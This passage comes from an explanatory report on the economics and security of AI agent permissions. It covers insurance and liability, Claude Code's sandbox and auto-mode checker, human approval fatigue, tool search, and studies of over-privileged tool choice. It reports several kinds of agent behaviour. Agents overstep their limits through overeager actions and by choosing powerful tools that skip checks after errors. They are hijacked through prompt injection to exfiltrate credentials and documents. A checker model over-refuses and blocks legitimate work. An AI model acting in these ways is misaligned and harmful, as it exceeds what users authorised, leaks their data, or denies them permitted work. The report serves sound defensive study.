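In the last row, the company spends $124,000 less than would be best for everyone together, which leaves them $153,000 worse off overall, even though nobody has miscalculated. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) makes the same point about American business as a whole: externalities can make it rational for private firms to spend too little. The shortfall has a limit, however. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) calculates that counting other people's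 losses raises the best spend by no more than 37% of those losses. In the example, others stand to lose $400,000 on average, and counting that raises the best spend by $124,000, or 31% of their losses.

The same reasoning applies to the sum of the four costs of a control. If a developer bears a share *s* of incident losses, the sum that matters to the developer is

*B* + *n*(*r* + *w* + *spL*)

A control that lowers *r* by enough to cover the cost of building it is worth having even when *s* is zero. A short, stable tool list can do this if the agent runs often enough. A control that raises *r* or *w* is worth having only if it reduces *spL* by more than it costs. For example, suppose the shop could screen its 100,000 emails a year for half a cent each, or $500, and that this would halve an expected incident loss of $4,000. If the shop bears all of that loss, screening saves it $2,000, so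 it buys the screening. If it bears only a fifth, it doesn't buy the screening, because the $400 saved is less than the $500 price.

The burden of delayed work can also fall on other people, and a developer may then overuse the control that causes the delay. Asking for the user's approval puts almost no burden on the developer, because the user spends the time. It may also shift blame to the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the person who approves an agent's last step can be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. The argument from externalities therefore implies that developers will prefer controls that burden other people, not that they will leave out protection altogether.

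### Liability and insurance for AI agents

Making developers liable would raise *s* directly. The usual economic rule puts liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that current law applies this rule badly to agents, because several companies may have contributed to a single mistake. Product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider of a faulty model. A contract can divide losses between that provider and the company using the model, but it does not help an outsider whom the agent harms. According to the paper, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who should be liable.

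Insurance can weaken or restore the incentive to protect an agent. If the company with the database buys a policy that pays 80% of any loss, at a price that doesn't depend on its security, it again bears only a fifth of the loss and spends nothing on protection. Economists call this problem moral hazard. If the insurer can instead observe the company's security and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, spending $124,000 on protection would cut the premium from $400,000 to $179,000. The company would then choose the same protection as it would without insurance.

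*Acting with AI* (2026) warns of moral hazard unless liability depends partly on verifying the limits placed on an agent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. It proposes higher insurance premiums for highly autonomous agents in sensitive work unless they have safety mechanisms, and points to car insurers, who once pushed for airbags.

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen up to then. Insurers have since begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and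 personal and advertising injury (libel, for example) arising out of a model that generates content. By August, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

The shop's wrongful refunds are purely financial losses, so these exclusions would barely affect them. Cyber insurance is more relevant. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their policies treat AI rather than adding exclusions. But those policies are usually written for losses that begin with a security event such as a break-in. A company might give an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data.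 There would be no conventional hacker, and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses that occur when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

An insurance exclusion leaves the company to bear the loss, which in Gordon and Loeb's model should make it spend more on protection. That works only if the company would be liable for the harm and could pay for it. If a small developer goes bankrupt, its victims bear the rest of the loss, so the developer had little reason to prevent that part. A company that can't tell whether it is covered may also misjudge its risk. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions and said there had been very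 few claims so far.

With so few claims, insurers find it hard to reward good controls with lower premiums. They had trouble doing this for ordinary computers too. Cyber insurers ask customers detailed questions about encryption, firewalls and logins, but *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that they have struggled to work out which controls reduce risk the most. Lawsuits can make this harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide an investigation's findings so that they can't be used as evidence of negligence.

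One response is to measure the agents themselves. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate insurable losses from an agent's observed behavior, where it runs and what its customers stand to lose. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million to combine monitoring with insurance. Harbor plans to watch all of a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Because it would pay when its blocking fails, it has a good reason to learn which blocks work.

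### Customers, reputation and large firms

Many companies bear more of the loss than this argument suggests. In the table, a company that bears 80% of the loss comes within $3,000 of the best result for everyone, and one that bears half achieves more than four-fifths of the possible saving. The finding that a company's best spend is zero also depends on its size. If a breach would cost $50 million and the company bears a fifth of it, its best spend is about $216,000. That is far below the $607,000 that is best for everyone, but it would pay for a good deal of protection.

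Damage to its reputation can increase a company's share of the losses from an attack. American banks refunded victims of online fraud, and Herley quotes PayPal's security chief saying that phishing was damaging the company's brand as well as its customers. Stripe decided to stop developers from connecting agents with full-access keys, probably because of similar concerns, since a payments company has much to lose if merchants stop trusting it.

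Customers can also refuse to buy an unsafe agent, but only if they can recognize one. Anderson illustrates the problem with a used-car market in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Two support agents may likewise look identical in a sales demonstration, even though one has a key limited to small refunds and the other can empty the account. Buyers who can't see that difference won't pay extra for the safer agent.

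Independent testing might help, depending on who chooses the tester. Anderson criticizes a European system in which vendors paid to have their own products evaluated and so shopped around for the easiest examiner. An earlier American system worked better in this respect because the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Similarly, a bank buying an agent can have its own security staff inspect the agent's credentials. A small shop usually has no such staff and must rely on the vendor's word or on what larger customers demand of the vendor.

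Even when a firm bears the full loss from a breach, the team that gave an agent broad access gets its work done sooner, while another department may have to deal with the breach. Gordon and Loeb leave such conflicts out of their model. Parkinson and colleagues propose an internal price, charged to the agent for authority it holds beyond a small baseline. In their illustration, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to combining material from untrusted sources, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. An agent with two of the three pays three times the base rate, and the system refuses it the third at any price. The agent can compare these prices while planning and give back access it no longer needs. But an agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so developers would have to build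 that aim into how it plans. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well this would work in practice.

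## The view that a fixed boundary pays for itself by replacing supervision

Requests for approval take developers little effort, but some people think they serve everyone else poorly. These critics argue that constant approval is slow and offers weak protection, so an enforced boundary or an automatic check can make an agent both faster and safer.

Suppose an employee at the shop has to approve every refund, which means stopping other work to read the email and the order. If a rule at the gateway allowed refunds of up to $100 and blocked larger ones, the agent could handle ordinary cases alone, and a distracted employee couldn't approve a $900 refund. In the sum of the four costs, the rule raises *B*, the cost of building, and lowers *w*, the delay on each task. If the employee was reviewing carelessly, the rule also lowers the expected loss, *pL*.

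Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic replaced user approval in two steps. It added a sandbox in October 2025 and an automatic checker, called auto mode, in early 2026.

### Why people approve almost everything

A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many actions, appeared within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August 2026.

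This was predictable from earlier research on permission screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that few people read or understand the permissions an app requests at installation, and that people accept consent boxes that look familiar. It adds a difficulty specific to agents, since the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

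That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid hundreds of them in a session.

A strict approval rule can leave users with no protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses nearly all checks. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

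The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if one requested action in 100 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a user can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Some users have also changed how they supervise. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more often while it works.

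### What the sandbox does and what it takes to maintain

Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to restrict shell commands and any programs they start. These commands and programs can change files only in the project folder and reach only approved sites, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

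Commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits don't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Suppose a programmer who costs $60 an hour gets 200 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each. The sandbox would save 14 minutes a day, or about $3,500 over a year of 250 working days. If it took as much work to set up and maintain as the administrator's short tool list, which cost $2,040 in the first year, it would pay for itself. At 20 prompts a day, it would save only $350 per programmer, so it would lose money for one programmer but still save money for ten sharing the same settings.

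Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude's own file tools and any MCP servers run outside it. To enclose everything, a developer can run the whole program inside a separate sandbox, a container, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), but must then list every folder the agent may write to and every site it needs. Cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, need almost no setup because Anthropic has already done that work.

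A badly drawn boundary can fail even if no one breaks through it. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needed in order to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

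Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but these are a poor substitute for live monitoring.

Still, a boundary works in cases where supervision doesn't. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request appeared to come from the employee, a checker looking for actions the user didn't want had nothing to flag. Limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

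### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode keeps the agent's access as it is and replaces the person who reviews its actions with a second model. Each action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
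2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder need no further check. Programmers normally keep old versions of their code, so they can review and undo these edits.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a fast filter. A model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
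5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The main target is overeager behavior, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

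The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. This makes the checker harder to manipulate, but it can't tell whether a job number came from a search or the agent made it up.

Anthropic measured the errors at each stage in early 2026.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
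|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower second check makes the agent more useful but less safe. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones. On average, the filter alone would block 850 of the harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the overeager ones, while the two stages together would block 40 and miss 1.7. The second check therefore avoids 810 needless blocks and lets through one more overeager action. If each needless block costs $1 in tokens and time, the second check is worth using only if the average overeager action costs less than about $780. Deleting an old branch of code probably costs less than that, but deleting a company's production database costs more.

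The 17% figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. (A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to shared code.)

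Auto mode is one of six permission modes in Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the checker approves; no edits until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything the checker allows |
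| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checker |

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default from Manual to auto mode on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, scripted runs still start in Manual, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

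Each check adds a short delay and uses tokens. Anthropic no longer charges individual and team subscribers for those tokens, but some business customers still pay for them. The amounts are probably small compared with the cost of a person's time. Five seconds of the $60-an-hour programmer's time costs about 8 cents. A check that reads 20,000 tokens would cost 4 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate, and less with caching.

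### Comparing the checker with people

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the mode was much safer than skipping permissions but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. How auto mode compares with manual approval therefore depends heavily on how carefully people review. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

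The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One likely reason for the low early rate is that they weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about.

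The decline does support a point in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer with limited attention and finds that asking more often can be less safe. Suppose a dangerous command comes late in a session of 100 actions. A person asked about every action has roughly a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, the person is less tired and might catch 17% of the dangerous commands among them. Even if a fifth of dangerous commands fall outside those ten, the overall chance of catching one is about 14%.

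People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Those who approved each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. An automatic reviewer blocked about 54%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

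The conditions in Yan's study favored human reviewers. Participants judged only 18 actions, each described in plain words. Seven of the 18 were out of bounds, so participants saw problems far more often than a programmer would. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many and read it as code. The two studies suggest that human approval can work for a few clearly described decisions but works badly for a long stream of technical ones.

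Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, auto mode's figure will look lower if the safety systems flag more minor problems in that mode, even if auto mode prevents no harm. A model also graded the sessions, and Anthropic sells the product being tested.

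Outside testing helps, though Anthropic commissioned that as well. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker and helped Anthropic strengthen it, which cut its miss rate on their artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wanted more independent confirmation (Willison (2026)). The Trajectory Labs result is also weak evidence for auto mode's checks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average even with the checks bypassed.

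The evidence for faster work is weaker. Among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But they chose to use it, and programmers who give agents long tasks have the most reason to do so and would probably produce more pull requests anyway. Someone also has to review the extra code. At Adobe and Nuro, a self-driving company, agents work in auto mode and engineers review the finished pull requests, so supervision now happens at the end of the job.

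### When nobody has stated the limits

A person who approves an action may know things that the agent doesn't, such as which files belong to a colleague. An automatic check needs another source for that information. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks designed to leave the agent's authority unclear. The checker approved most of the out-of-scope actions, and many actions that changed something never reached it.

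In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's permission checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. When the researchers submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions twice more, it approved 10 and then 16.

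Poor judgment by the checkers was only part of the problem. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's test files from one project. They gave the checkers the same actions again and had the agents redo the tasks.

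| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked | Tasks finished correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 21% → 49% |

In the repeated tasks, none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action. This is some of the best evidence that a boundary can improve both safety and efficiency, since one sentence made the agents safer and far more likely to finish the job. The researchers also don't sell any of the products. But they took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so it was always complete and correct, while real users would have to know the limits and think to state them.

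A stronger model didn't make up for the missing sentence. When the researchers switched Claude Code's checker to Claude Opus 5.5, it missed just one of the 24 actions. This was only because the model refused to answer whenever an action reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Yan's study shows how hard it is to get the limits from users. One group of participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but the time saved was unclear once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. They also blocked only about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, compared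 with 60% for people who judged every action separately. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead.

A fixed boundary is more likely to be worth the effort of setting up if someone who understands the system sets it once for many users. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Cowork. It doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary for them.

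### Measuring autonomy

Counting approval prompts alone can't show whether a boundary works well, because bypassing every check would remove nearly all the prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while remaining secure. A consequential action is one that could do harm, such as sending data or changing a file.

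They use two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. The second is the task completion rate at *k*, or TCR@*k*:

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all tasks attempted

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four with no approvals, three with one approval each and one with three approvals, and it fails the other two. Its TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@3 is 80%. The approvals total six.

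Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of strict defenses. In those tests, the defenses cut task completion by up to 30%. But the protected agent had no human help, and it was compared with an unprotected agent that would be safe to use only if a person approved every consequential action.

The researchers tested four designs on office, banking and travel tasks. Three track whether information comes from a trusted source and ask for approval only when an action might break a security rule. The results below are for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

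| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks sources | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans ahead to avoid approvals | about 17 | 59.1% |

The last design also allows fewer and better questions. If a user wants the agent to carry out ten tasks listed in an email, the system can ask once whether to trust the email, rather than asking about each task. The user can probably judge whether the email is trustworthy.

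These measures assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. They also measure only security against prompt injection. An agent could complete every task without approval, follow all the rules about trusted sources, and still delete the wrong branch because it misunderstood its user.

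## Does an agent with fewer tools have less power?

Unlike a fixed boundary, a short tool list may limit only what the model sees, not what the agent can do. The shop, for example, hid its refund tool but left the payment key on the server. Developers can now get most of the token savings without removing any tools, and some of the shortest tool lists give an agent very broad authority. Both facts weaken the argument for cutting tools, which assumes that one cut lowers both token costs and the damage an agent could do.

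### Tool search

With tool search, the model starts with a tool for finding other tools:

1. The developer sends all the definitions to the model's provider and marks most of them as deferred. The provider keeps those out of the model's context.
2. When the model needs a tool, it searches for one, for example with the word "refund".
3. The provider adds the full definitions of the closest matches, usually three to five, to the context.
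4. The model calls one of them in the normal way.

In an Anthropic example with more than 50 tools, loading every definition at the start uses about 77,000 tokens of context. Tool search reduces that to about 8,700, including 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the definitions it finds. In the tests described earlier, hiding most tools also made Claude more accurate. On 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, OpenAI's version cut total token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's figure is probably a better guide to actual cost savings, because it covers whole tasks rather than just the starting context.

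Tool search also avoids the caching problem that makes changing tool lists expensive. Deferred definitions are never part of the opening text, so the cached opening stays the same when the model loads a new tool. But each search adds a step. Anthropic sees less benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

None of this reduces the agent's authority. Suppose the shop's agent uses tool search and reads an email with a hidden line asking for a $900 refund. The refund tool isn't in its context, but a model that follows the instruction can search for "refund" and load it, which adds only one step to the attack. An unexpected search for a refund tool might alert a monitoring system, but it wouldn't stop the refund.

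A developer can make the search restrict authority by controlling which tools it returns. In one of OpenAI's two versions, the developer's own program looks up the tools, so it could leave out any that the current user isn't allowed to use. The program would also have to refuse calls to those tools, in case the model guessed their names.

Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, according to the company's *Scale to many tools with tool search*. GitHub has also added it to the command-line version of Copilot. The number of tool definitions in an agent's context is therefore becoming a worse guide to what the agent can do.

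### One tool that can run anything

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, removed most of the tools from d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The agent finds answers by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* lists the 17 tools in the old version. Vercel kept the one that runs SQL and replaced the other 16 with one that runs any shell command.

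| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Vercel reports that success rose from 80% to 100%, with 37% fewer tokens and answers 3.5 times faster. But the test had only five questions, so the rise in success comes from one more correct answer. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of such tests.

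The step counts are also inconsistent. The old agent took 100 steps on its worst question, which alone would bring the average over five questions to at least 20, so the reported average of 12 must exclude that question or count steps differently. The gain in speed seems more reliable. If the worst question was one of the five, the new agent was still about 2.6 times as fast on the other four.

ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that a newer model may explain part of the improvement, but Qu's published code uses Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions. ZenML also points out that Vercel sells the sandbox and other products used in the new design. Qu says the approach worked because the files describing Vercel's data were clear and consistent, and that with messy files the agent would only have written wrong queries faster.

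Removing 16 tools barely reduced d0's authority. Judging by their names, most of them looked up descriptions of the data, checked queries or formatted results. Vercel kept the SQL tool, which could reach the data itself. The new shell tool is potentially far more powerful than the 16 it replaced, because a shell can run any program on its machine. On an engineer's laptop, it could read saved passwords, delete folders or send files to a stranger.

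Vercel limits d0 in other ways. The shell runs in a sandbox that holds copies of the files describing the data, so a command that deleted the copies would leave the originals intact. Vercel says the SQL tool has read-only access to the company's data warehouse, so it can't change any records.

Reading can still do harm. ZenML notes that Vercel doesn't explain what limits apply to the shell commands. If the sandbox can reach the internet, a hijacked agent could put query results into a command that sends them to an attacker. A shell sandbox needs to limit both file access and network traffic, as Claude Code's does.

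A general tool can also cost more than a narrow one. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared three agents that answered questions about GitHub issues and pull requests. One could only query a database, one had a shell, and one could only search and read files.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
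| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The SQL agent had much less authority than the shell agent and did better on every measure. Some of the gap came from flaws in the test, including slow operations across 68,000 files and five questions with wrong or ambiguous expected answers. The gap narrowed considerably once Goyal and Vercel's engineers fixed these flaws. An agent with both SQL and a shell was then the most reliable, because it checked its query results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent.

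The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Vercel's agent used the shell to read documentation but still used SQL to query the data. Cost probably depends more on whether each tool suits the material than on how many tools the agent has.

### Calling tools from code

Developers can also let the model write a program that uses the tools, which Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling. Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 lines of expenses enter the model's context. With programmatic calling, the model writes a script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares each total with the employee's limit. The script runs in a sandbox, and only the names of the two or three people who overspent enter the context. Anthropic found that this cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588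 to 27,297.

The same approach works for tool definitions, which the developer can store as files for the model to open when needed. In one example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. But running code that an agent writes requires a secure sandbox, monitoring and limits on computing resources. The developer pays more to build the system in return for a lower cost per task.

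Keeping results out of the context can also improve security. If a script only counts the complaints in the shop's inbox, instructions planted in those emails never reach the model. But a script can also repeat a harmful action quickly. For example, it could issue fifty refunds in a loop without waiting for the model to request each one. Anthropic requires developers to choose which tools a script may call, and recommends operations that are safe to repeat, which refunds usually aren't.

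An agent with only a few tools can still have broad authority. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server for Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites. The server has just two tools, one for searching Cloudflare's available operations and one for running code that uses them. Together they cover more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses where a program can request particular operations). Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each endpoint had its own tool. An agent with these two tools and a full-access credential could change almost anything in a customer's account.

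The sandbox and the credential limit what this agent can do. The code runs in an isolate, a small sandbox with no file system and, by default, no direct access to outside addresses. According to Cloudflare, the code receives a function for making requests but has no access to the credential. Users choose which permissions to grant when they connect the agent. Carey considers this safer than a shell, which gives attackers much more to exploit.

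An agent that can only read firewall rules has the same two tools as one that can delete them, and the tool definitions take up the same 1,000 tokens. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore saves no tokens. Choosing permissions takes the user a little time, and more if the agent later needs one it lacks.

### When agents choose the more powerful tool

Broad authority would matter less if agents always chose the weakest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. An agent can complete each task with any of six tools, three with ordinary access and three with more access than necessary. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the employee database and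 skip the checks.

The researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the agent five turns. They counted how often it used a stronger tool before it had tried all three weaker ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents much more likely to choose a stronger tool. GPT-5.2 picked one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In a later experiment with the same tasks, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool 8.1% of the time when nothing failed. When the weaker tools failed at first, it moved to a stronger one too early in 56.6% of tasks. Making weaker tools more reliable should therefore both save time and reduce risk.

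Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from choosing more powerful tools than it needs. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the model chose unnecessarily powerful tools in 60.7% of tasks, up from 50.4% before the training. The tasks were all legitimate, so learning to turn down harmful requests didn't help.

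The later experiment, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added labels such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to the tool descriptions to tell agents how powerful each tool was. It also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a stronger one. Of the eight models tested, Qwen3.5-397B improved the most.

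| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the rate in the first column but mostly delayed the use of a stronger tool. The agent tried each weaker tool once and then switched to a stronger one, even though any of the weaker tools would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction worked better, probably because it told the agent to retry.

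Avoiding powerful tools can also leave work unfinished. Without the added instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of all tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0% and cut its use of stronger tools to 2.0%, so clearer directions improved both safety and efficiency.

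Targeted training also helped. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks without stronger tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general abilities changed little.

These tasks are simpler than real work because a weaker tool is always sufficient, which an agent can't normally count on. Even so, neither training nor instructions came close to eliminating the behavior in the models most prone to it. A company that can't accept the remaining risk has to block the stronger tool, because blocking works regardless of what the model chooses.

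### Unlocking tools when the task needs them

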